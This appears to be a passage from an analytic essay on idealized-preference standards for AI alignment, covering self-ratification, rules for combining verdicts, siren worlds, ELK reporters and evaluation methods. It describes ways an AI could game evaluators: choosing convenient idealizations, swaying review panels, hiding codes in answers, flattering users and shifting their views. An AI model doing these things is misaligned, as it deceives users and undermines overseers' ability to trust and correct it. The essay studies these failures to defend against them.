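The philosopher Connie Rosati raises a related objection, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity means choosing what sort of person to become, unlike choosing between peach and liquorice ice cream, which leaves the chooser's tastes unchanged. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that he would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

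Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. He adds that her objections apply to accounts that require full information, not to those based on what someone would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Similarly, Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, abandons preferences formed with complete information and unlimited powers of thought, and defends those that people can form from accurate information and careful judgment. How much information they need may vary with the person and the choice.

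This makes the idealized Bob easier to recognize as Bob, but it leaves more room for choice in how to idealize him. "All the information" at least sounds like a single standard, whereas a month of reading and a year of reading could both count as enough.

The LessWrong post suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament. Designers would simulate many versions of Bob, starting from different dates and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No member would need to have lived every life, which avoids the disagreement between dates and both problems with erasing memories. But someone has to choose the members. As crazy88 and their co-author point out, if most of Bob's possible lives would drive him mad, choosing members at random could give mad versions of him a majority. An AI that could choose the members would have as much freedom as one that could choose the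 procedure.

### Why more observation does not settle it

Idealization corrects a person's mistakes while keeping what he wants, so it has to separate his mistakes from his wants. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that an AI could build an accurate model of how someone makes decisions, divide the model into values and beliefs, and replace the beliefs with its own better ones.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what a person wants from his biases and errors. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which records what he wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns what he wants into behaviour and includes all his biases and errors. His behaviour, or policy, is π = *p*(*R*). The AI sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

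Suppose Bob watches conspiracy videos every evening. Each row of this table fits his behaviour perfectly.

| What Bob wants | How he turns it into behaviour |
|---|---|
| To watch the videos | He always does what he most wants |
| To avoid the videos | He always does what he least wants |
| Nothing in particular | He watches the videos whatever he wants |
| To know the truth | He mistakes the videos for good evidence |

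The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this. Watching Bob in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the AI already knows what he would do in all of them.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. In any reasonable programming language, the explanations in the first three rows are about as short as possible, because each needs little beyond a description of what Bob does.

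A realistic explanation has to describe human error in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so it is probably longer. It is also barely simpler than its exact opposite, because reversing both what Bob wants and how he pursues it leaves his behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The four rows still aren't equally defensible, because hardly anyone would believe that Bob always does what he least wants. People often agree about one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need some of these assumptions as well as its observations.

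But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Judgments about people's reasons also vary between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. So although shared assumptions rule out the absurd explanations of Bob's behaviour, they may not settle whether he loves the videos or is mistaken about them.

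### Can designers live with the disagreement?

Carlsmith considers several reasons not to worry. Different procedures might all reach the same conclusions if they ran for long enough, though nobody knows whether this would happen. They could also agree about many things without agreeing about everything. For example, none of his plausible idealized selves would devote the world to torturing cats or eating bricks. And many useful ideas have vague boundaries, just as some men are clearly bald although nobody can say exactly how little hair that takes.

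crazy88 and their co-author add that a philosophical theory that defines what is good for someone has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a procedure for guiding an AI only has to be accurate enough to lead to a good result. Christiano, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, suggests idealizing in small steps, much like his chain of delegates, and starting with obvious problems such as the threat of extinction or destructive conflict. He concedes that even these steps involve value judgments, because they may favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others.

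Sobel's argument for an accurate understanding of the options also rules out procedures that deceive Bob or leave him ignorant. But a month with the critics and a month with believers might both give him accurate information about different things.

These replies work well for a person looking for guidance, who can avoid doubtful cases or treat them as a matter of taste, but less well for a system that gains when such cases are decided in its favour. The vagueness of "bald" is harmless until a government exempts bald men from tax, which gives men with thinning hair a reason to claim they are bald. Similarly, an AI that can choose among defensible idealizations has a reason to look for acts that are acceptable under some of them but not others.

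Suppose an act is bad, and each of ten defensible idealizations has a 10 per cent chance of approving it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the act is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one approves it is therefore about 65 per cent, so an AI that needs only one approval will usually find one.

If the ten always make the same mistakes, the chance falls back to 10 per cent, because consulting all of them is the same as consulting one. If they share a single verdict half the time and err independently the other half, the chance is about 38 per cent. It rises to 100 per cent if each procedure approves in exactly the cases where the other nine don't.

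If the AI needs every idealization to approve, correlation has the opposite effect and makes wrongful approval more likely. Suppose each of ten idealizations has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly approving. The chance that all ten do so is 1 in 10 billion if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always make the same mistakes. Defensible idealizations of one person will probably share many mistakes, since they start from the same brain and often from the same designers' assumptions. Their unanimous approval is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

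### Four ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose designers agree on three idealizations of Bob, in which he lives among believers, reads the critics, or talks the matter over with friends. Under policy A, the AI shows him conspiracy material. Under policy B, it shows him documentaries about real government cover-ups. It can also do nothing. These are invented scores:

| | After living among believers | After reading critics | After talking with friends | Average | Lowest |
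|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.67 | 1 |
| **Policy B** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4 |
| **Inaction** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The choice depends on the rule for combining the scores, and on whether policy B is available.

| Rule | Choice with B available | Choice without B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI picks the idealization | A | A |
| The highest average wins | B | A |
| The highest worst score wins | B | Inaction |
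| Every idealization must prefer the policy to inaction | B | Inaction |

An AI that picks the idealization chooses A and reports a score of 9, even though B is better than inaction by all three standards and A is worse by two of them. The other rules all choose B when it is available. They disagree when B is missing, and an AI that decides which policies to propose could leave B out. Under the averaging rule, it could then get A approved while reporting every score accurately.

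Averaging lets one enthusiastic idealization outweigh two that object, and it assumes that a point is worth the same to each of them. Suppose the designers halve every score from the Bob who lived among believers. He still ranks the policies in the same order, but without B the averages are 2.17 for A and 2.5 for inaction, so the rule selects inaction. Someone has to decide how much each idealization's points are worth, and that decision gives an AI another opportunity for manipulation.

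Judging by the worst score protects Bob from a policy that one idealization considers terrible. But the result depends on where each scale starts. If the designers subtract 8 from all of the believer's scores, which again leaves every idealization's preferences unchanged, he gives 1 to policy A and −5 to inaction. The lowest score for A is still 1, but the lowest for inaction is now −5, so A wins under this rule when B is missing.

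Requiring every idealization to score the policy above inaction avoids both problems, because it never compares scores across idealizations. Carroll and colleagues use a similar rule for the versions of a person that an AI could bring about. However, the result depends on how bad inaction is. If Bob were in danger and every idealization scored inaction at 0, both A and B would pass, and the designers would need another rule to choose between them.

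### Siren worlds

A good rule for combining verdicts may still fail if the AI can search through enough options. Suppose all the idealizations share the same weaknesses, so that each bad act has a 10 per cent chance of being approved by all of them. If the AI can consider 20 such acts, and the chances are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that every idealization approves.

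Stuart Armstrong illustrates the danger of wide searches with *siren worlds*. In his example, an AI secretly wants to harm people but can only design future worlds for them to inspect. Any world they approve will come about exactly as designed. The AI looks for one they will find irresistible, with enormous suffering hidden where they won't notice it. A whole world is far more complicated than any set of checks, so there is plenty of room to hide things. Inspecting it might even feel to people like learning about their own values, with each doubt answered by what seems like a new insight.

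The argument doesn't need a hostile AI. If worlds that look good but hide suffering are possible, an unlimited search for the world that inspectors like most could find one without anybody intending it. Armstrong considers the reply that good worlds should be more common, since making people happy seems simpler than making them miserable and hiding it. He answers that a search for the most appealing world also finds *marketing worlds*, which are designed in every detail to impress, though they hide no suffering.

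Suppose an inspector measures happiness under two rulers. One ruler lets people live happy, independent lives, and the other controls lifelike puppets. If both rulers know how the inspector measures happiness, the puppets can score higher, because happy people don't spend all day showing that they are happy.

A smaller search can give a better result. Suppose one possible world in a million is good and one in a trillion is a siren world. A search through 10 million random worlds will almost certainly include a good one and has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a siren world. A search through 10 trillion will probably include several siren worlds, and they will score highest because they appeal so strongly to the inspector.

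Armstrong suggests accepting a world that is good enough instead of searching for the one with the highest score. Another option is to consider only the results of, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. This works only if none of the decisions involves launching an AI that itself searches for whatever impresses the inspector. Either approach may miss the best world.

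Armstrong developed the idea of siren worlds partly in response to Christiano's 2012 design, in which the person at the imaginary computer could inspect as many worlds as he liked before giving his verdict. If he falls for a siren world, the standard itself favours that world, even though nobody has influenced the real person. Requiring several idealizations to agree would help if they fell for different tricks, but a wide enough search could still find a world that appeals to all of them.

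### Fixing the procedure first

Designers can most directly stop an AI from choosing a convenient idealization by choosing one themselves before it acts. They don't need to prove theirs is the best. If reading the critics for a month and talking with friends for a month are equally defensible, they can toss a coin, provided they do so before the AI commits itself and keep to the result. In the three-policy example, a random choice among the three idealizations would lead to policy A one time in three and to policy B otherwise.

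Choosing one procedure and putting it beyond the AI's reach loses whatever the rejected procedures would have revealed. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, as with any standard the AI can't change. And a procedure written in ordinary language still has to be interpreted. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) examines a similar problem in the written principles that guide chatbot training, where somebody has to decide which principle matters most. If a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating, a chatbot could list the possible illnesses to be accurate, send him to a doctor because it should refer people to experts, or tell him to rest to reduce his anxiety.

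Buyl and colleagues find that the people who label training data have a lot of this discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses their results, reports that in a surprisingly large share of the data, principles conflict or none is decisive. Labellers sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles pointed the same way, so the principles developers write down can differ from the ones they enforce.

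An instruction such as "let Bob hear the strongest arguments on each side" leaves similar discretion to whoever picks the arguments. A precise mathematical procedure would leave less, but the designers would have to make all these decisions themselves.

### Requiring agreement

Designers can keep several idealizations and let the AI act only where they all agree, much as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. This stops the AI from justifying what it does to Bob by finding one idealization that approves, but it also rules out some acts that would be good for him. If one idealization in a hundred would object to a painful but effective treatment, the AI can't recommend it.

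Agreement also depends on which idealizations are included. Adding an eccentric one can block almost any action, and removing a cautious one can let a harmful action through. Designers therefore have to choose the set before the AI acts, just as they would have to choose a single procedure. With a set, they can include several idealizations when they can't decide between them, but the AI will then act less often.

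Designers could also forbid some conduct regardless of what idealized people would want. *Position* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and respect for predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals requires them. If idealized humanity approved of a kindly deception, an AI under this rule would still have to tell the truth. The proposal leaves people free to disagree about anything beyond this minimum.

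Requiring honesty and lawfulness as a floor reduces the harm that an AI can do with a convenient idealization, but designers need a reason to let that floor override people's idealized values. *Position* acknowledges that those values are not guaranteed to favour honesty and lawfulness. The designers must also say what honesty requires, because an AI that shows Bob only half of the evidence, all of it accurate, might claim to have met the rule.

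### Leaving the choice to people

Designers could let people choose among the idealizations as cases arise instead of settling everything in advance. A panel could review what each idealization implies about the conspiracy material and decide which to follow. This allows for correction, and the panel could notice considerations that nobody had thought of when the AI was built.

Buyl and colleagues compare such discretion to that of judges, who also have to balance conflicting principles. But judges usually work within precedents and review, and the law develops slowly enough for others to correct them. An AI can apply one doubtful interpretation in millions of conversations before anyone reviews it. Buyl and colleagues also found that the people labelling training data often used their discretion arbitrarily, so a panel's choices might depend on who sits on it.

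The greater difficulty is that an AI may influence the people who choose the idealization. It doesn't need to change Bob if it can persuade the panel that nobody should judge a belief without first living among people who hold it. It could describe that procedure more attractively than the alternatives, bring cases to the panel in a helpful order, or ask for a ruling just after a case in which the critics were wrong. Because the panel's choice determines *f*, the process is riggable even if the AI can't change any fact about Bob. Over several years, an AI that everyone consults could also change which idealizations people consider defensible.

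Designers can reduce this influence by having the panel choose a procedure before anyone tells it which policy each procedure favours. They can also apply the panel's rulings only to later conduct, so that an AI can't act first and look for a justification afterwards. But the AI would still gain by influencing rulings on what it plans to do next. To prevent that, the panel would have to work without the AI's advice and without members whose views the AI had already shaped. The panel would then have less help understanding the procedures, and suitable members would become harder to find as more people used the AI.

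## Checking an AI against preferences nobody can observe

Designers can fix one idealization procedure, keep all its inputs away from the AI, and still not know what the idealized Bob wants. There is a correct answer, but nobody can look it up. Any test of the AI therefore relies on an *estimate of the standard*, meaning what an evaluator or an AI believes the idealized preferences to be.

If the standard is *S* = *f*(*x*), we can write the evaluators' estimate of it as *E* = *g*(*e*), where *e* is the available evidence and *g* is how they draw conclusions from it. Putting *f* and *x* beyond the AI's reach does not protect *e* or *g*.

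Suppose again that an AI can show Bob conspiracy material ten times, and that the idealized Bob would score each showing at −100. The true total for showing it is −1,000, and leaving him alone scores zero. The panel that evaluates the AI doesn't know this, and assigns a probability *p* to the idealized Bob loving the material and scoring each showing at +100. Its estimate of the total is therefore 2,000*p* − 1,000. If *p* is 10 per cent, the estimate is −800, and the AI scores better by leaving Bob alone. If the AI can raise *p* to 90 per cent, the estimate becomes +800 while the true total stays at −1,000.

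### How influence returns through the evidence

One of the three conditions for making self-ratification impossible was that the AI's score must not depend on an estimate it can affect. The argument that this condition is hard to meet has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can observe idealized preferences, so a test has to use an estimate of them.
2. The estimate comes from the judgment of present people or from an AI's prediction, and both depend on evidence.
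3. The AI under test can affect that evidence, or whoever interprets it.
4. Some of these effects raise its estimated score without raising its true score.
5. Developers who train and select AIs by estimated score will favour those that have such effects.
6. An AI can therefore pass because of its own influence, although the standard never moved.

In such a test the estimate does the job of the standard, so changing the estimate is self-ratification by another route.

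Step 1 has exceptions when the reflection is short. Ron, who asked for the wrong pneumonia medicine, can learn which one works, and evaluators can then see what he asks for. Nobody can observe what a person would want with full information, or after deliberating in a world without the AI. If the reflection takes a year, the result also comes too late to judge what the AI does this week. Developers could have a sample of people reflect for a year, which would improve their estimates for other cases, but they would still have to rely on estimates there.

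An AI that aimed at what Bob really wants, as in the design by Everitt and colleagues, would have no reason to mislead anyone for the sake of a score. But its developers would still have to estimate what he really wants in order to check whether they had built that AI.

**Step 2** still holds even if the designers define the standard mathematically, as Christiano did in 2012. An exact definition removes doubt about what the standard is, but nobody can carry out the calculation, so somebody has to guess the result from evidence.

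Designers have the most control over **step 3**. They can use evidence from before the AI existed and evaluators who have never spoken to it. Evaluators are difficult to isolate completely from the AI's influence, though, because they have to find out what it did, and it can act in ways that look good in a log. It may also influence what Bob tells them in an interview.

**Step 4** would be false if only the truth could persuade the evaluators, because the AI could then change their estimate only by improving it. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. A panel with time and access to records should resist false claims better than people in a 14-minute chat, but probably not well enough to make the step false.

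**Step 5** doesn't require an AI that intends to deceive. Suppose developers are choosing between two versions of an assistant. The first deserves 60 points by the true standard, and the panel gives it 60. The second deserves 50, but it explains itself so persuasively that the panel gives it 65, so the developers release it. If they choose this way over many versions, the assistant will accumulate traits that lead panels to overrate it.

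In many ordinary tasks, the easiest way for an AI to look good is to do what an idealized user would want, so the argument has little force. It matters most where serving people well is difficult and evaluators can't easily tell whether an AI has done it.

### What Bob would want, or what evaluators will accept

An AI that has studied Bob may predict his reflective judgment better than any panel could, so designers might ask it what the idealized Bob would want. But the AI could be reporting either its prediction or whatever answer the evaluators will accept.

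Christiano and colleagues analysed this difference with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a security camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Developers train a *reporter*, an added component that uses the same internal information as the predicting part to answer people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and they hope it will stay honest in harder ones.

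Training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the system has worked out about the world in human terms. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

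In the simple cases used for training, people believe what is true, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same marks. The developers therefore can't tell from the marks which one they have produced.

Human error makes the problem worse. Suppose the developers train on 1,000 questions and get 20 of the answers wrong. A perfect direct translator matches 980 of their answers, but a perfect human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

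Christiano and colleagues chose facts about diamonds and cameras partly because such facts aren't "philosophically fraught". Idealized preferences are philosophically fraught, and they also provide fewer cases to train on. Developers can stage a theft and know the right answer. They can also check predictions about the idealized preferences of people like Ron, who need one fact and a minute to think. But they have only evaluators' opinions about what anyone would want after ten years of reflection. If they train on those opinions, a system that predicts the opinions will score perfectly, while one that predicts the idealized Bob will be marked down wherever the evaluators are wrong about him.

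In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the diamond example, offered prizes for ways to get the honest kind of reporter. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but could still think of ways for the main families of proposals to fail.

Some entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same picture, while a direct translator distinguishes a real diamond from a photograph of one. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the answers that fit the picture.

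Others proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as defending the sensors. Random answers would fail this test. A dishonest reporter could still help the second AI by hiding a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers makes such codes harder to use, but the Center could imagine situations in which one would still work.

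Developers could also penalize an AI whose answers switch suddenly between similar cases. Imagine a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, since almost the same thing happened, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". But an AI may store its information in a form where a tiny internal change, such as adding the word "not", stands for a large change in the world. Honest answers would then switch suddenly too.

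The Center wanted methods that would work in every case it could imagine, so a method that failed its test might still work on a real system. Evaluators could adapt the thief's screen to predictions about Bob. They would prepare a series of records of an AI manipulating him, each with slightly fainter signs of manipulation than the last, and ask the AI under test whether the idealized Bob would approve. If its answer changes from no to yes at the point where human readers stop noticing the manipulation, it is probably predicting the readers' judgment rather than the idealized Bob's.

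### Judgments that people can collect

Nobody can ask the idealized Bob what he prefers, so evaluators have to collect judgments from real people and existing systems. Each method can reveal some kinds of influence but will miss others.

**Judgments recorded before exposure.** Developers can interview Bob before he first uses the AI and store his answers securely. If he later approves of something he had condemned, they know that he changed but not whether the AI caused it. They therefore also need to interview similar people who never get the AI and see how much their views drift over the same period.

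The interview itself may affect the preferences Bob expresses. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether the researchers asked them to choose between options, rate them or price them. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference to begin with. A record of Bob's firm opinions is therefore more trustworthy than a record of his vague ones. Either record covers only the questions somebody thought to ask.

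**Judges who have never dealt with the AI** can notice that something has gone wrong with Bob when Bob can't. They are most useful when many users have changed together, since those users will seem normal to one another. But the judges may use their own values when they should use Bob's, and they may not know things he has learned. They also see the AI only through a record, which should come from a logging system that the AI can't write to. If the record includes the AI's explanation of its conduct, the judges could give a provisional verdict before reading the explanation.

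**Delayed judgments.** Asking Bob again after several months will expose influence that wears off, as most of the AI's persuasive effect did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. This works only if the AI leaves Bob alone in the meantime, and it can't reveal a change that lasts.

Even without persuasion, a person's immediate behaviour can be a poor guide to what she wants. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who decides whether to start something by considered judgment, but how long to continue on impulse. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer she finds distracting. An app that maximizes listening time will keep playing the singer. If she listens to the singer for 30 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10, she has to refuse the singer more than two times in three before calm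 music earns the app more listening time.

Each time the user refuses, she gives up something she would have enjoyed a little, so correcting the app is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that every such user has a critical horizon, and that users who plan less far ahead than this end up serving the app's goal. Letting users signal disapproval through a small effort, such as one extra click on a button that does nothing else, can shorten that horizon considerably.

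Evaluators could use the same method to separate considered judgments from impulsive ones. However, Shirali assumes that the user's interests stay fixed throughout a session, so the model doesn't cover an AI that changes them. If the AI had changed Bob's interests so that he wanted more videos, he would willingly make the extra click to ask for them.

Evaluators can show Bob everything the AI did to him and why, then ask whether he still approves. He may withdraw his approval if it depended on a lie or on a trick that works only in secret, but if the AI changed his tastes, he will still approve.

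A complete record of a year's conversations would be too long for Bob to read, so somebody has to choose what goes into a summary. If the AI under test writes it, the AI gets another chance to influence him. A useful summary would also cover what the AI didn't tell him, such as sources it decided not to show him or the opposite advice it gave to a user with different opinions.

**Predictions from independently built systems.** Several developers could have their own AIs predict the idealized Bob's verdict from the same early evidence. This may expose a false report by the AI under test, because the other AIs have no particular reason to repeat it. But different companies train their systems on much the same text and often reward them for pleasing similar evaluators. If all the systems have learned to predict what evaluators will accept, their agreement is evidence only that evaluators would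 accept the predicted verdict.

Developers can partly check whether two systems make the same mistakes by testing them on short cases like Ron's, where developers can find out the answer. Suppose each system is wrong in 10 per cent of these cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 1 per cent. If both are wrong in 8 per cent, they are mostly making the same mistakes, and a second opinion adds little. Even if their errors are independent in short cases, the systems could still make the same mistakes in long ones.

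### When 90 per cent of users approve and 40 per cent of outsiders do

Suppose evaluators compare 200 people who have used an AI for a year with 200 judges who never have. The judges read the full record of what the AI did. In this invented example, 180 of the users (90 per cent) approve of the AI's conduct, compared with 80 of the judges (40 per cent).

The gap is 50 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one sample to another, is

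√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = √0.00165 ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 points. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 42 to 58 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

A difference between the users' ratings of the AI's conduct and the outside judges' ratings could have nothing to do with the AI's influence. If people chose whether to use the AI, those who signed up may have liked this sort of conduct from the start. Evaluators can rule that out by deciding at random who uses the AI. The ratings could also differ because the users are judging their own lives, while the judges are reading about strangers. To separate this from the effect of exposure to the AI, evaluators could have the users judge strangers' records too.

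Even if these checks show that the AI caused the whole gap, the evaluators don't know which group is closer to the truth. Let *q* be the percentage of people in either group whose idealized selves would approve. The users' error is 90 − *q* and the judges' error is 40 − *q*. The difference between these errors is 50 for every value of *q*, so the gap contains no information about *q*.

| Share whose idealized selves would approve | Users' error | Judges' error | What the AI did |
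|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | −50 | Taught users something the judges don't know |
| 65% | +25 | −25 | Taught users something, and made them too favourable |
| 40% | +50 | 0 | Distorted the users' judgment |
| 10% | +80 | +30 | Distorted the users' judgment, while its record misled the judges too |

The gap does prove that at least one group is off by 25 points or more, whatever *q* is. But an AI that taught people to enjoy a demanding sport could produce the same figures as one that drew them into a conspiracy movement. Outsiders might read about the early mornings and sore muscles and see no appeal in the sport, while the users know how much better they feel.

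Evaluators can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If the judges hear from an independent source what the users have learned, and their approval rises from 40 to 80 per cent, missing information probably explains most of the gap between the two groups. If the users read the record and their approval falls from 90 to 50 per cent, most of the gap probably depended on something the AI had hidden. If neither group's approval changes, the users may have acquired a taste that one must experience to understand, or one that the AI imposed on them, and reading the record won't show which.

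A stronger test would randomly assign people to one of two assistants, one that favours the conspiracy material and one that opposes it. If most people in both groups end up approving of the material, the assistants' opinions can't explain the approval, and the users may have discovered something about the material. If 90 per cent approve in one group and 10 per cent in the other, approval depends heavily on which assistant a person got. The two groups were alike at the start, so *q* is about the same for both, and the approval rate in at least one group must differ from it by 40 points or more. The test doesn't show which assistant caused the error. It also exposes people to an influence that evaluators suspect is harmful, so it should perhaps be limited to a short trial with consenting adults.

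### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Outsiders can compare a model's conduct with such a document, but not with idealized preferences. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that one reason the company publishes its Spec is to give people something concrete to examine and question.

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that comes close to idealization. OpenAI wants a model to look beyond a user's immediate wishes and consider what they would say if they knew more, noticed consequences they had missed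 and had time to think. For instance, the model can warn someone about to send an angry email that they may later regret it.

But OpenAI doesn't want the model to act on its forecast of what the user would decide on reflection as if it were "a decision the user has already made". It rejects models that pursue immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. It applies the same approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI itself.

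OpenAI thus treats a guess about idealized preferences as a reason to start a conversation, which limits the harm from a wrong guess. If the model wrongly predicts that the user will regret the email, she spends a few seconds reading the warning and sends it anyway. If the model had instead withheld the email without telling her, its mistake would have overridden her decision.

The approach protects Bob less, because he makes the final decision by his current preferences, and the model helps form those when it chooses which considerations to raise. It might question his angry emails but never another evening of conspiracy videos. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves these "red line" principles unchanged. OpenAI wants models to make their actions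 legible and to flag signs that oversight has been compromised, which would give evaluators better evidence.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is an easy case too, since most people have sent one and regretted it. It gives little guidance about a user who has spent a year changing his mind and is pleased with the result.

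In *Claude's Constitution*, which guides the training of its Claude models, Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. By good values it means genuine care and ethical motivation combined with practical wisdom, not a fixed list of correct values. It acknowledges that relying on judgment sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". An evaluator can check whether a model broke a rule, but has to form an opinion about whether it judged well, and the model may be able to influence that opinion. Anthropic accepts that clear rules make more sense in some situations, including when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

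Both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short of their documents. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

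*SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well models follow such documents, mentions an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, although OpenAI's guidance prohibited this. Readers could recognize the flattery in single answers, but they would find it much harder to notice a model changing its users' views over many months, because each answer might comply with the document on its own.
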